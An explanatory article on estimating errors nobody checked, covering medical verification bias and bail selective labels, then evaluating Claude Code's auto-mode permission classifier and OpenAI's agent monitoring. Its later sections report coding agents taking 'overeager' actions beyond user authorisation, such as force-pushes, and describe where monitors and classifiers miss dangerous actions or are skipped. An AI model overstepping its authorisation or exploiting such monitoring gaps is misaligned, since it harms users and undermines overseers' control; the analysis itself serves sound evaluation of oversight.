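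They compared the results to a random sample with equal numbers of pages from each confidence band. For hate speech, the classifier mislabeled 27% of the workers' submissions and 9% of the random sample. For adult content, it mislabeled over 25% of the submissions and 16% of the sample. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had been 100% confident that the page was harmless. The errors also appeared to form coherent groups that the classifier had missed entirely, which helps anyone trying to fix it.

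In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016), Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues automated the search for confident errors. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on pictures of black dogs and of cats that were not black. It learned to rely on colour, so it confidently classified white dogs as cats. Their method first groups confident predictions that have similar features and confidence. It then draws one random example from each group for a person to label. After that, it draws mostly from groups where it has found many errors, but gives extra weight to groups it has rarely sampled.

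The search soon concentrated on groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and mostly avoided white cats. It did better than random selection and than checking the least confident predictions first. Lakkaraju and colleagues say this works only if confident errors cluster and the available features can distinguish the clusters. The search would be no better than random selection at finding an isolated error, or one caused by something the features don't record. Their threshold for a confident prediction was only 0.65, so the results may not carry over to much more confident errors.

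*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* combines the two kinds of search. Its method learns readable rules that approximate how the model makes its confident predictions, then gives crowd workers one rule at a time to challenge.

### Why a search gives no error rate

The 27% in Attenberg and colleagues' experiment describes only the pages that workers chose to submit. The system showed workers the classifier's verdict before they submitted a page, so the figure excludes any pages they tried and dropped. The Horvitz–Thompson formula requires dividing by each page's inclusion probability, which nobody knows here. The same submissions could come from a web with a thousand such errors or a million. By contrast, one could turn the 9% from the stratified sample into an error rate by weighting each confidence band by its share of pages.

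An unsuccessful search is just as hard to interpret. If 300 random checks find no errors, the rule of three puts an upper bound of about 1% on the error rate. That bound doesn't apply when a searcher chooses the checks, because the searcher may have looked in the wrong places.

The automated search comes closer to giving an error rate because it draws at random within each group. Weighting its first draws, one from each group, by group size would give an unbiased but very noisy estimate of the error rate among confident predictions. Simply pooling the later draws with the first would bias the estimate downward, as with the pilot samples in the exam audit.

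Companies can still use both methods if they search first and then audit what the search left unchecked. In the running example, suppose searchers check 300 of the 9,000 confident outputs and find 60 of the 180 errors. Auditors then draw 450 of the remaining 8,700 at random and find 6 more. Each of those 450 represents about 19 outputs, which gives an estimate of 116 errors among the 8,700. The 60 errors from the search count only once each, because people checked every output in that group, so the estimated total is 176. The calculation would be just as valid if the search had found nothing, because the estimate for the remaining outputs depends only on the random draw.

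## Medical tests and bail decisions: estimation without a random audit

Researchers can't always check cases at random. Doctors won't biopsy a patient with a clear scan just to measure how often scans miss cancer, and courts don't release defendants at random. Researchers in both fields have to estimate hidden errors from checks that people made for other reasons, so they rely on assumptions instead of random selection.

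### Verification bias

To evaluate a medical test, researchers compare its results with a definitive check, such as a biopsy. Most patients who test positive get the check, but few who test negative do. A study that counts only the checked patients makes the test look better at finding illness than it is, a distortion known as verification bias. Begg and Greenes published a correction for it in 1983, and Choi and colleagues point out that using confidence to choose which of a language model's answers to review creates the same problem.

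| Test result | Patients | Checked | Ill among the checked | Estimated ill in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 200 | 200 | 120 | 120 |
| Negative | 800 | 80 | 4 | 40 |

Of the 124 checked patients who were ill, 120 had tested positive, which suggests a sensitivity (the medical term for recall) of 97%. The Begg–Greenes correction instead calculates the illness rate separately for each test result and applies it to everyone with that result. Since 4 of the 80 checked patients who tested negative (5%) were ill, it estimates that 40 of all 800 patients who tested negative were ill. The estimated sensitivity is then 120 out of 160, or 75%.

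By contrast, the bias makes specificity, the share of healthy people who test negative, look too low. Among the healthy patients who had the check, 76 of 156 (49%) had tested negative. The corrected figure is 760 of 840 (90%).

Let T be 1 for a positive test, D be 1 for illness and V be 1 if the patient had the definitive check. The corrected sensitivity is

P(T = 1) × P(D = 1 | T = 1, V = 1) / Σ P(T = t) × P(D = 1 | T = t, V = 1)

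with the sum running over t = 0 and t = 1. The arithmetic is the same as in a random audit, with each checked negative standing for ten. But in an audit the company sets the one-in-ten chance, whereas here doctors picked the 80, and the correction assumes that those 80 resemble the other 720. The general form of this assumption is called missing at random:

P(D = 1 | T, X, V = 1) = P(D = 1 | T, X, V = 0)

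where X stands for everything else in the records. The name is misleading, because the doctors' choices needn't be random. They can check older patients ten times as often, as long as the records include age and the analyst applies the correction within each age group.

Leaving out a recorded fact can change the estimate considerably. Suppose 100 of the 800 negatives had a recorded symptom. Doctors checked 40 of these and found 3 ill, and they checked 40 of the other 700 and found 1 ill. The first group contains an estimated 7.5 ill patients and the second 17.5. That makes 25 missed cases instead of 40, and estimated sensitivity rises to 83%.

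Sampling error matters too, because the estimate depends on four ill patients. Even if the missing-at-random assumption holds, the exact 95% interval for 4 out of 80 is 1.4% to 12.3%, which puts sensitivity between about 55% and 92%.

### Signs missing from the records

Doctors also notice things they don't write down, such as a patient who looks unwell. If they check those patients more often, the unchecked ones will be healthier than the checked ones with the same records. A sensitivity analysis recalculates the answer for different strengths of this effect. (The name has nothing to do with the sensitivity of the test.)

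Let r be the illness rate among unchecked negatives divided by the rate among checked negatives. The 720 unchecked patients then include 720 × 5% × r = 36r ill ones, so the test's sensitivity is

120 / (124 + 36r)

| r | Illness rate among the unchecked | Missed cases | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 22 | 85% |
| 1 (missing at random) | 5% | 40 | 75% |
| 2 | 10% | 76 | 61% |
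| 20 | 100% | 724 | 14% |

The naive estimate of 97% is therefore correct only if doctors found every ill patient who had tested negative. Values above 1 are also possible. If the definitive check is an operation, doctors may avoid operating on the frailest patients, who could be more likely to be ill.

The study's records are the same for every value of r, so choosing a plausible range takes medical knowledge. One way to judge a value of r is to ask how strong an unrecorded sign of illness would have to be to produce it. Suppose 80 of the 800 negatives looked unwell, and doctors checked 40 of them and 40 of the other 720. If 8% of the patients who looked unwell were ill, compared with 2% of the rest, doctors would find the same 4 cases. About 17 of the unchecked patients would be ill, so r would be 0.47 and sensitivity 85%. A sign that marks patients with four times the risk and makes a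 check nine times as likely would therefore change the sensitivity estimate by 10 percentage points.

### Cancers that appear after the scan

Some errors that nobody checked for can become apparent later. In breast screening, an interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues, 2026) uses these cancers to evaluate AI triage in the Swedish MASAI trial. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists.

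*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist read the scans with low or intermediate risk scores and two read those with high scores, so the software did not clear any scans on its own. The software also helped radiologists spot suspicious areas. The trial therefore tests a lighter human review of low-risk scans and can't show how many cancers would be missed if nobody read them.

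| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives group sizes of 53,043 and 52,872, so the rates correspond to about 82 and 93 interval cancers. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial met its goal of showing that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%. A news report, ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, says that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%, but the interval is so wide that the difference could easily be due to chance.

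Only some interval cancers are screening errors. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found visible signs of cancer in 37 (31%). In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists classed 17% of 46 cases as clear misses and another 22% as showing small but significant signs. Many of the remaining tumours had probably grown since the scan. In a randomised trial, such tumours should be about equally common in both groups, so they add noise to the comparison without favouring either group.

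Counting interval cancers can also understate the misses, since a slow-growing tumour may cause no symptoms before the next screening. The MASAI figures suggest this happened. They imply that screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the standard group. Adding the interval cancers gives totals of about 420 and 355, although randomisation should have made the groups nearly equal. If the standard group also had 420 cancers, its screening found only 62% of them, not 74%. Chance could explain part of the gap, and some of the extra tumours found with AI might never have caused symptoms.

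A more direct approach is to have people read the scans that the AI would exclude. Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, tested a strategy in which no radiologist reads low-risk scans. All 31,301 women also had standard double reading, so radiologists read the excluded scans too. The AI strategy cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, though it called back more women for further tests. This design reveals cancers that radiologists see and the software rates as low risk, but cancers that both miss can be found only through symptoms or a later scan.

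Another trial, ScreenTrustMRI, offered MRI scans, which are more sensitive, to women with negative mammograms and a high AI risk score. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that the rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among women who had the MRI. This shows the value of a second look at high-risk negatives, but it gives no information about cancers in women with low scores, which are the cancers the software would have confidently missed.

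### Bail and the selective labels problem

Waiting doesn't reveal the outcome when the decision itself prevents it. A judge who jails a defendant before trial will never learn whether that person would have missed court. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). It makes risk-prediction algorithms hard to test, because outcomes are known only for defendants whom judges considered safe enough to release, and judges based those decisions partly on information that isn't in any record.

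Their method, contraction, uses the fact that some judges release more people than others. If a court assigns cases more or less at random, each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. The comparison then works as follows:

1. Take the cases of the most lenient judge.
2. Rank the people whom that judge released by the algorithm's predicted risk.
3. Treat the riskiest as jailed until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge.
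4. Count the failures among those who remain, and compare them with the stricter judge's failures.

For example, a lenient judge and a strict judge each have 1,000 cases. The lenient judge releases 900 people, of whom 180 miss court, and the strict judge releases 800, of whom 150 miss court. From the lenient judge's 900, the algorithm picks the 100 riskiest to jail, and 50 of those had missed court. That leaves 800 released and 130 failures, 20 fewer than under the strict judge. The calculation uses only observed outcomes, because the algorithm only jails people whom the lenient judge had released.

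Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used differences between judges alongside other methods. In one simulation, an algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. The second figure is harder to establish because jailing fewer people means releasing some whom judges had jailed, and contraction can't estimate crime at release rates above the most lenient judge's.

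### Objections to the leniency method

Some defendants never get released, whichever judge they see. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) gives the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. Positivity fails in such cases, so comparing judges provides no information about them. In the example above, the most lenient judge jailed 100 people, and contraction keeps all of them in jail. Contraction therefore tests the algorithm combined with that judge's decisions, not the algorithm by itself.

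De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling this gap with the experts' own decisions. If experts almost always decide a certain kind of case the same way, their method treats that decision as the true answer. They tried it on data from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, using only the first report about each of 47,305 children. Officials there learn whether a child had to be removed from home only if a call worker orders an investigation. The extra labels made no difference to the model's overall accuracy on the real data, probably because the method could confidently predict few of the decisions not to investigate. The assumption is also risky because experts can share a misconception, a possibility De-Arteaga and colleagues leave for later work. The equivalent for AI outputs would be to count an answer as right whenever several models agree on it, which fails when the models share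 mistakes.

Judges also have options besides jailing defendants or releasing them outright. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a judge often sets an amount of money, and the defendant goes free only if able to pay it. Whether an outcome becomes visible then depends partly on the defendant's finances. Defendants who have paid also have a financial reason to return to court, so their behaviour may not show what they would do if released without payment.

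Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that judges might have other aims too, such as a special concern about violent crime or racial inequity, and that an algorithm that predicts only missed court dates would then be solving a different problem. They report that the simulated gains extended to every category of crime and could come with smaller racial disparities.

As in medicine, an analyst can also model the unrecorded signs. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) adds an unseen variable that affects both the judge's decision and the defendant's chance of missing court. Varying the strength of these effects shows how much the estimated failure rate could change. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes newer work by Ben-Michael and colleagues that improves on existing rules of thumb for selective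 labels and tests more efficient estimators on a criminal justice case.

### What the differences between judges can prove

The assignment of a judge is what economists call an instrument. It changes the chance that an outcome becomes visible without affecting the outcome itself. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, work out what such an instrument can establish. Let Z identify the judge, D be 1 if the defendant goes free and Y be 1 if a released defendant misses court. Under one further condition, the share of all defendants who would miss court if released is exactly

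Cov(DY, Z) / Cov(D, Z)

where Cov is the covariance. With two judges, this is the difference in failures divided by the difference in releases. For the lenient and strict judges it gives (180 − 150)/(900 − 800), or 30%.

That answer is impossible. The lenient judge's 900 released defendants include 180 failures, so even if all 100 jailed defendants would have missed court, there would be 280 failures out of 1,000, or 28%. The formula fails because it assumes that the failure rate among all defendants equals the rate among the extra people the lenient judge released. When judges use unrecorded signs to jail the riskiest people first, those extra people are riskier than average. The assumption would be correct if, for example, the records contained everything relevant to predicting the outcome.

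Chen and colleagues therefore also derive bounds that don't need this condition. Each judge's records give a range for the failure rate. At the low end, nobody in jail would have failed, and at the high end, everyone would have. Random assignment means that the same true rate must lie in every judge's range, so

lower bound = the highest of the judges' lower ends

upper bound = the lowest of the judges' upper ends

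The strict judge's range of 15% to 35% contains the lenient judge's range of 18% to 28%, so here it doesn't narrow the estimate. Using several judges can narrow it if the analyst calculates the bounds separately for each type of case, because one judge may release nearly everyone accused of theft and another nearly everyone accused of a drug offence.

Chen and colleagues tested both approaches on 10,459 home loans with known repayment records, hiding some outcomes according to the decisions of ten simulated loan officers. Classifiers trained with the bounds did better than those trained with the exact formula, even when the formula's condition held. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the formula requires a ratio that is hard to estimate accurately.

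### Worst-case bounds for unreviewed outputs

The same reasoning gives the range for the running example without its audit. Let p be the share of outputs under review and μ the error rate among them. The errors found make up pμ of all outputs, and the remaining 1 − p could be all right or all wrong. The overall error rate therefore lies between

pμ and pμ + (1 − p)

With p = 0.1 and μ = 0.3, the range is 3% to 93%. Its width is always 1 − p, here 90 percentage points, regardless of the number of outputs. Such ranges show what can be proved from the labels alone. Choi and colleagues stress that they are "not sampling confidence intervals."

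Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, confirm that the range of possible failure rates cannot be narrowed without restrictions on how cases were selected, since any rate from 0 to 1 among the unlabelled cases fits the data. If labels are missing at random and every kind of case has at least some minimum chance of being labelled, the data determine the rate exactly. Assumptions between these two extremes narrow the range without reducing it to a single value. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy develop a general method for these intermediate cases in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022).

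The table applies several assumptions to the running example, in which the true overall error rate is 4.8%.

| Added information or assumption | Hidden errors | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 9,000 | 3% to 93% |
| Confident outputs are wrong no more often than reviewed ones | 0 to 2,700 | 3% to 30% |
| Error rate keeps falling as confidence rises | 0 to 1,800 | 3% to 21% |
| A second office reviews 3,000 outputs | 60 to 7,060 | 3.6% to 73.6% |
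| Second office, and error rate keeps falling | 60 to 270 | 3.6% to 5.7% |
| Users report 45 errors, which is 20% to 50% of those hidden | 90 to 225 | 3.9% to 5.3% |
| Random audit of 450 (95% interval) | 70 to 290 | 3.7% to 5.9% |

The third row is for a case where the error rate was 40% in the less confident half of the 1,000 reviewed outputs and 20% in the more confident half. If the rate never rises with confidence, it can't exceed 20% above the threshold. The second office works like a lenient judge. The company sends it a random half of a larger stream of outputs, and it reviews the 3,000 least confident in every 10,000. It finds the usual 300 errors in the least confident 1,000 and another 60 in the next 2,000, a rate of 3%. Under the same assumption about confidence, at most 3% of the remaining 7,000, or 210, are wrong.

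That range is as narrow as the audit's, but it depends on a pattern that might not continue. If one shared misconception made 30% of the 1,000 most confident outputs wrong, those 300 errors alone would raise the overall rate to at least 6.6%, outside the range. Attenberg and colleagues found confident errors of this kind when they paid people to look for them.

### Which assumptions an AI log can support

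Medical records and AI logs tend to have opposite weaknesses. Doctors check at least a few patients of most kinds, so positivity is plausible, but missing at random may fail because doctors may act on signs they don't record. When a confidence threshold determines which outputs people review, missing at random holds by construction, since selection depends only on a logged number. But positivity fails because nobody reviews outputs above the threshold, so the Begg–Greenes correction has no data for estimating their failure rate. Logs can have both weaknesses when people choose what to check, as users of coding agents do.

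A log can support the leniency method if it records which office or reviewer was responsible for each output, including the outputs that nobody opened. The company can then test whether the offices received similar mixes of requests and confidence scores. The test would expose an obviously unfair assignment, such as one office getting all the difficult requests. However, only a record that software assigned the outputs at random rules out differences that the log doesn't capture.

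A log can be used to test the assumption that error rates fall as confidence rises, but only up to the highest threshold that any office uses.

User reports prove that some hidden errors exist, which raises the lower bound. To get an upper bound, the company must know what share of errors users report. It could estimate that share from an earlier random audit by checking how many of the errors found had also led to complaints. Users may report a smaller share of the wrong answers that sound certain.

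Choosing between two algorithms doesn't always require an error rate. Liu, Molinari and Velez show how to prove that one algorithm is better than another whatever the missing labels are. They fill in every missing label in the current algorithm's favour and test whether a rival still performs better.

In the running example, the company could grade a new model on the 1,000 requests whose correct answers reviewers have recorded. If the new model gets 150 of them wrong, it makes 150 fewer errors there than the current one. Suppose the two models give different answers to only 100 of the other 9,000 requests. On the 8,900 where they agree, they make the same number of errors. Even if the new model is wrong and the current one right on all 100 disagreements, the new model makes 50 fewer errors in total. With more than 150 disagreements, the records might not show which model makes fewer errors,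 but the company could then review just the disagreements.

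## Claude Code's auto mode: what published miss rates show

A company that runs coding agents could usually check a random sample of their actions, which doctors and courts often can't do with their cases. But the published evidence on dangerous actions comes mostly from cases that somebody noticed, planted or flagged.

Claude Code is a program from the AI company Anthropic in which the model Claude writes and changes software. Claude works through tool calls, such as reading a file, editing one or running a command on the user's computer. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user to approve most edits and commands. In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, judges many of these actions instead.

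Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several plans would start in auto mode from August 14, 2026. Anthropic's documentation now lists it as the starting mode on every plan for people who use Claude Code in a terminal or in the editor VS Code. With a few exceptions, each action goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt.
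2. It automatically approves actions that only read, and edits to most files in the project folder.
3. The classifier judges nearly everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

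A confident error here is a dangerous action that the classifier allows. The hidden failure rate is the share of allowed actions that are dangerous.

### Actions with no chance of review

The classifier never sees most of the actions in the first two steps, so positivity fails for them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that project edits are exempt because checking them would slow down routine coding and users can review them later through version control. This is a reasonable safeguard for source code, but restoring the old version of a file may not undo the damage if another program has already acted on the edited one.

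The user's own rules create another gap. When auto mode starts, Claude Code suspends broad rules, such as one that allows any shell command, but keeps narrow ones. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, a narrow rule can still let through a destructive argument without the classifier checking it. Users can close most of this gap with a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier.

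OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature with a similar limit. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the feature "only evaluates actions that ask to cross a boundary."

### The 17% miss rate

Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The classifier allowed 17% of them. If that means 9 of the 52, the exact 95% interval runs from about 8% to 30%. (The interval is approximate, because another rate reported for the same 52 cases, 6.6%, isn't a whole number of cases. The rates may be averages over several runs.)

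The 52 cases came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, as would a larger sample collected the same way. Suppose people notice half of all dangerous actions, and the classifier misses 17% of those but 40% of the rest. Its true miss rate would be 28.5%, but the test would still give 17%.

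The unnoticed actions could plausibly be harder for the classifier too. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history. An employee could easily make the same mistake and approve the action, which would then probably never enter the test set.

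Anthropic also used this test set to tune the classifier and to decide what information it receives. That tends to make the measured miss rate too low, as happens when lawyers choose a score cutoff and validate it on the same sample. On the other hand, the 17% was measured with the classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The default is now Sonnet 5, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work.

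Miss rates in adversarial and outside stress tests have ranged from 7%, in a test Anthropic reports, to 81%, in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). These rates depend heavily on which cases the testers chose.

### From a miss rate to a hidden failure rate

A miss rate describes dangerous actions only. To find out how many allowed actions are dangerous, one also needs to know how common dangerous actions are. Let d be the share of actions reaching the classifier that are dangerous, m the miss rate and f the share of safe actions that the classifier blocks. Then

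hidden failure rate = dm / [dm + (1 − d)(1 − f)]

The numerator is the share of actions that are both dangerous and allowed, and the denominator is the share of all actions that are allowed. Anthropic measured f at 0.4% on 10,000 tool calls by its employees. With m = 17% and d = 1 in 1,000, the hidden failure rate is about 17 per 100,000 allowed actions.

| Dangerous actions among those judged | If 8% get through | If 17% get through | If 30% get through |
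|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 81 per 100,000 | 172 per 100,000 | 303 per 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 per 100,000 | 17 per 100,000 | 30 per 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 per 100,000 | 1.7 per 100,000 | 3 per 100,000 |

Varying the miss rate m across its whole interval changes the answer by a factor of about four, while varying d across these three values changes it by a factor of about 100. A better estimate of m is therefore of limited use without an estimate of d.

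The blocked actions could be used to estimate how many dangerous actions got through. If people checked every block among 10,000 actions and confirmed that 8 were dangerous, a miss rate of 17% would imply 8/0.83, or about 9.6, dangerous actions in total, of which 1.6 got through. This takes much less work than checking the allowed actions, because there are few blocks. But the estimate depends on a miss rate measured on dangerous actions that someone noticed. If the true miss rate were 50%, the same 8 blocks would mean that another 8 dangerous actions got through.

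Neither calculation covers actions that skip the classifier. Suppose 100,000 actions run, of which the classifier allowed 40,000 and the other 60,000 skipped it. At a rate of 17 per 100,000, about 7 of the allowed actions are dangerous. If only 1 in 10,000 of the actions that skipped the classifier is dangerous, that adds another 6.

### Planting dangerous commands

Seeding errors avoids the problem of unnoticed cases, because the researchers know how many errors they planted. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company to do coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command did no harm because it never ran.

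| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic reports how many commands the testers and auto mode each blocked, how many only the testers blocked, and how many only auto mode blocked. The other numbers follow by subtraction. The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and auto mode blocked 89%. If the commands are independent, the sampling margin is about two percentage points for each rate. It would be wider if the study used many copies of a few commands, since auto mode would then tend to block all copies of a command or none.

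The larger uncertainty is whether the planted commands resemble real ones. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, but an overeager action can look like sensible problem-solving. The testers also weren't risking their own code, so they may have been less careful than real users.

Testers blocked about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, but if the commands weren't planted at random times, part of it could instead arise because testers who clicked through prompts quickly were more likely to reach the fiftieth.

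### What happens when human decisions count as the truth

Suppose a company had the testers' decisions but didn't know that every planted command was dangerous. If it treated those decisions as correct, it would count only 143 commands as dangerous. It would conclude that auto mode missed 6 of them, or 4%, when auto mode actually missed 11% of all the planted commands. It would also count 800 of auto mode's 937 blocks, or 85%, as false alarms, though all of them were correct.

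Auto mode missed 4% of the commands that testers blocked and 12% of those they approved. A test set built from noticed failures would therefore show a miss rate of 4%. This supports the suspicion that the 52 overeager actions understate the miss rate, though some of those actions were flagged later, and Anthropic's employees may be more alert than the testers.

An approval in a permission log is weak evidence that an action was safe. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people approve commands by reflex. Some of the difference may exist because people disagree with plans more often than with individual commands.

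A random audit would be unreliable if its reviewers were as inattentive as the testers. In the running example, an audit of 450 confident outputs contains 9 errors on average. Reviewers who caught 13.6% of errors would find about one, and in about 29% of audits they would find none. Dividing the number found by 0.136 corrects the average but also multiplies the sampling noise by more than seven. A reviewer whose only job is to judge one action, with time to read the session, should do much better than someone trying to finish a coding task.

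Careful reviewers may still disagree about what is dangerous. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model label 125 agent actions as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one 45. Turan chose mostly hard cases and used simulated reviewers, so people may agree more often on ordinary actions.

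Turan also simulated a reviewer who judges the first 25 actions perfectly and then gets tired. When the system sent every action to that reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64%. This result depends on an assumed rate of fatigue, not on data from people. The assumption that the reviewer starts out perfect also seems too generous, since Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

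### Capture–recapture

Comparing the errors that two imperfect reviewers find can sometimes show how many both missed. The method comes from counting animals. Biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

For errors, let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers that the two reviewers find and m₁₂ the number that both find. The estimated total is

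N = n₁n₂ / m₁₂

The seeded study makes it possible to test this, because the true total is known. The testers blocked 143 commands, auto mode blocked 937 and both blocked 137, so

N = 143 × 937 / 137 = 978

The true number was 1,053, so the method's estimate of 978 was about 7% too low. At least one side had already blocked 943 of those commands, so the method only had to estimate how many both had missed. Its estimate was 978 − 943 = 35, but both had actually missed 110.

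The formula assumes that the two reviewers' chances of finding an error are independent. Auto mode blocked 96% of the commands that testers blocked, and the formula assumes that it blocked 96% of the rest too, but it blocked 88% of them. The classifier was more likely to block commands that were obvious to people, so the overlap was too large and the estimated total too small. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the usual 95% interval around 978 runs only from about 947 to 1,009.

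A sensitivity analysis can allow for this dependence. Let k be the odds ratio, which is the odds that auto mode blocks a command that a tester blocked, divided by the odds that it blocks one that a tester approved. The estimated total is then

943 + 35k

Independence means k = 1. In this study k was about 3.1, which gives the true total, but k is known only because Anthropic planted the commands. With real actions, someone would have to guess k, and a guess of 10 would give a total of about 1,290.

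The method would probably do worse on real actions, which range from blatant to subtle, because two reviewers are then more likely to find the same ones. If the study had included another 1,000 commands so subtle that neither side blocked them, the estimate would still be 978. False alarms also distort the estimate, because an action that only one side wrongly blocks counts as an error that the other side missed.

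### Comparing flagged sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was serious enough to affect a live system, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Manually approved sessions also had the higher rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

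These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what else the safety systems flagged. In the following invented example, each mode has 100,000 sessions. The last three rows show different possibilities for auto mode, all producing the published 2.4%.

| Mode | Sessions with serious harm | Of those, flagged | All flagged sessions | Harmful share of flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | 100 | 60 | 952 | 6.3% |
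| Auto mode, equally harmful | 100 | 60 | 2,500 | 2.4% |
| Auto mode, a tenth as harmful | 10 | 6 | 250 | 2.4% |
| Auto mode, twice as harmful | 200 | 60 | 2,500 | 2.4% |

If the two modes are equally harmful, the flag can create an apparent difference by picking up harmless sessions more often in auto mode. This could happen because auto mode sessions run longer and so contain more actions that look suspicious. If auto mode is ten times safer, the flag can hide most of that advantage. If the flag catches a smaller share of the harm in auto mode, auto mode can look safer even when it is more harmful.

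For each mode, the total number of sessions and the number flagged would show how often flagged sessions with serious harm occur, but not how much harm the flag missed. Because of the selective labels problem, estimating the missed harm would take a random sample of unflagged sessions. Comparing the modes is also difficult because users choose their own. People who work on live systems may prefer manual approval, in which case their sessions would contain more serious harm whichever mode they used.

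### What the evidence supports

Anthropic's main claim is that auto mode is at least as safe as the way people use permission prompts. This comparison doesn't require the hidden failure rate, because if the same commands went through both kinds of review, the share that is dangerous would cancel out. In the seeded study, testers missed 910 commands, almost eight times as many as the 116 that auto mode missed. Real commands may be harder to judge than the planted ones, but the difficulty would have to affect the classifier far more than people to reverse that gap.

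Auto mode also encourages people to let Claude do more. Anthropic reports that business customers' employees who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. Even if they ran twice as many commands, a miss rate one-eighth as high would still mean fewer misses in total. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips nearly all permission checks, so any reasonable classifier would be an improvement for those users.

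The case for auto mode is weaker for people who read every prompt carefully. Anthropic calls it "arguably a regression" for them, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The evidence seems good enough to justify auto mode for people who approve prompts out of habit, but a company can't use it to estimate how many dangerous actions to expect in a month.

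### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system in which GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the full record of a session after it ends, including the agent's reasoning, and sends suspicious cases to people. By March 2026, OpenAI had run the system for five months on tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and no real conversation triggered the highest level.

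OpenAI reported that the monitor had flagged every incident employees reported separately, along with others they might not have noticed. This is encouraging, but it measures recall only on incidents people noticed, like the 52 overeager actions. In Anthropic's seeded study, auto mode blocked 96% of the commands that testers blocked but missed 110 that testers had approved.

OpenAI acknowledged that it can't yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses on real, open-ended work. People see only the sessions that the monitor flags, partly to protect employees' privacy, so an unflagged session has no chance of human review through this system. Less than 0.1% of the traffic is not monitored at all. In ten million sessions, that could be almost 10,000, or about ten times the number of alerts.

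### A random audit of allowed actions

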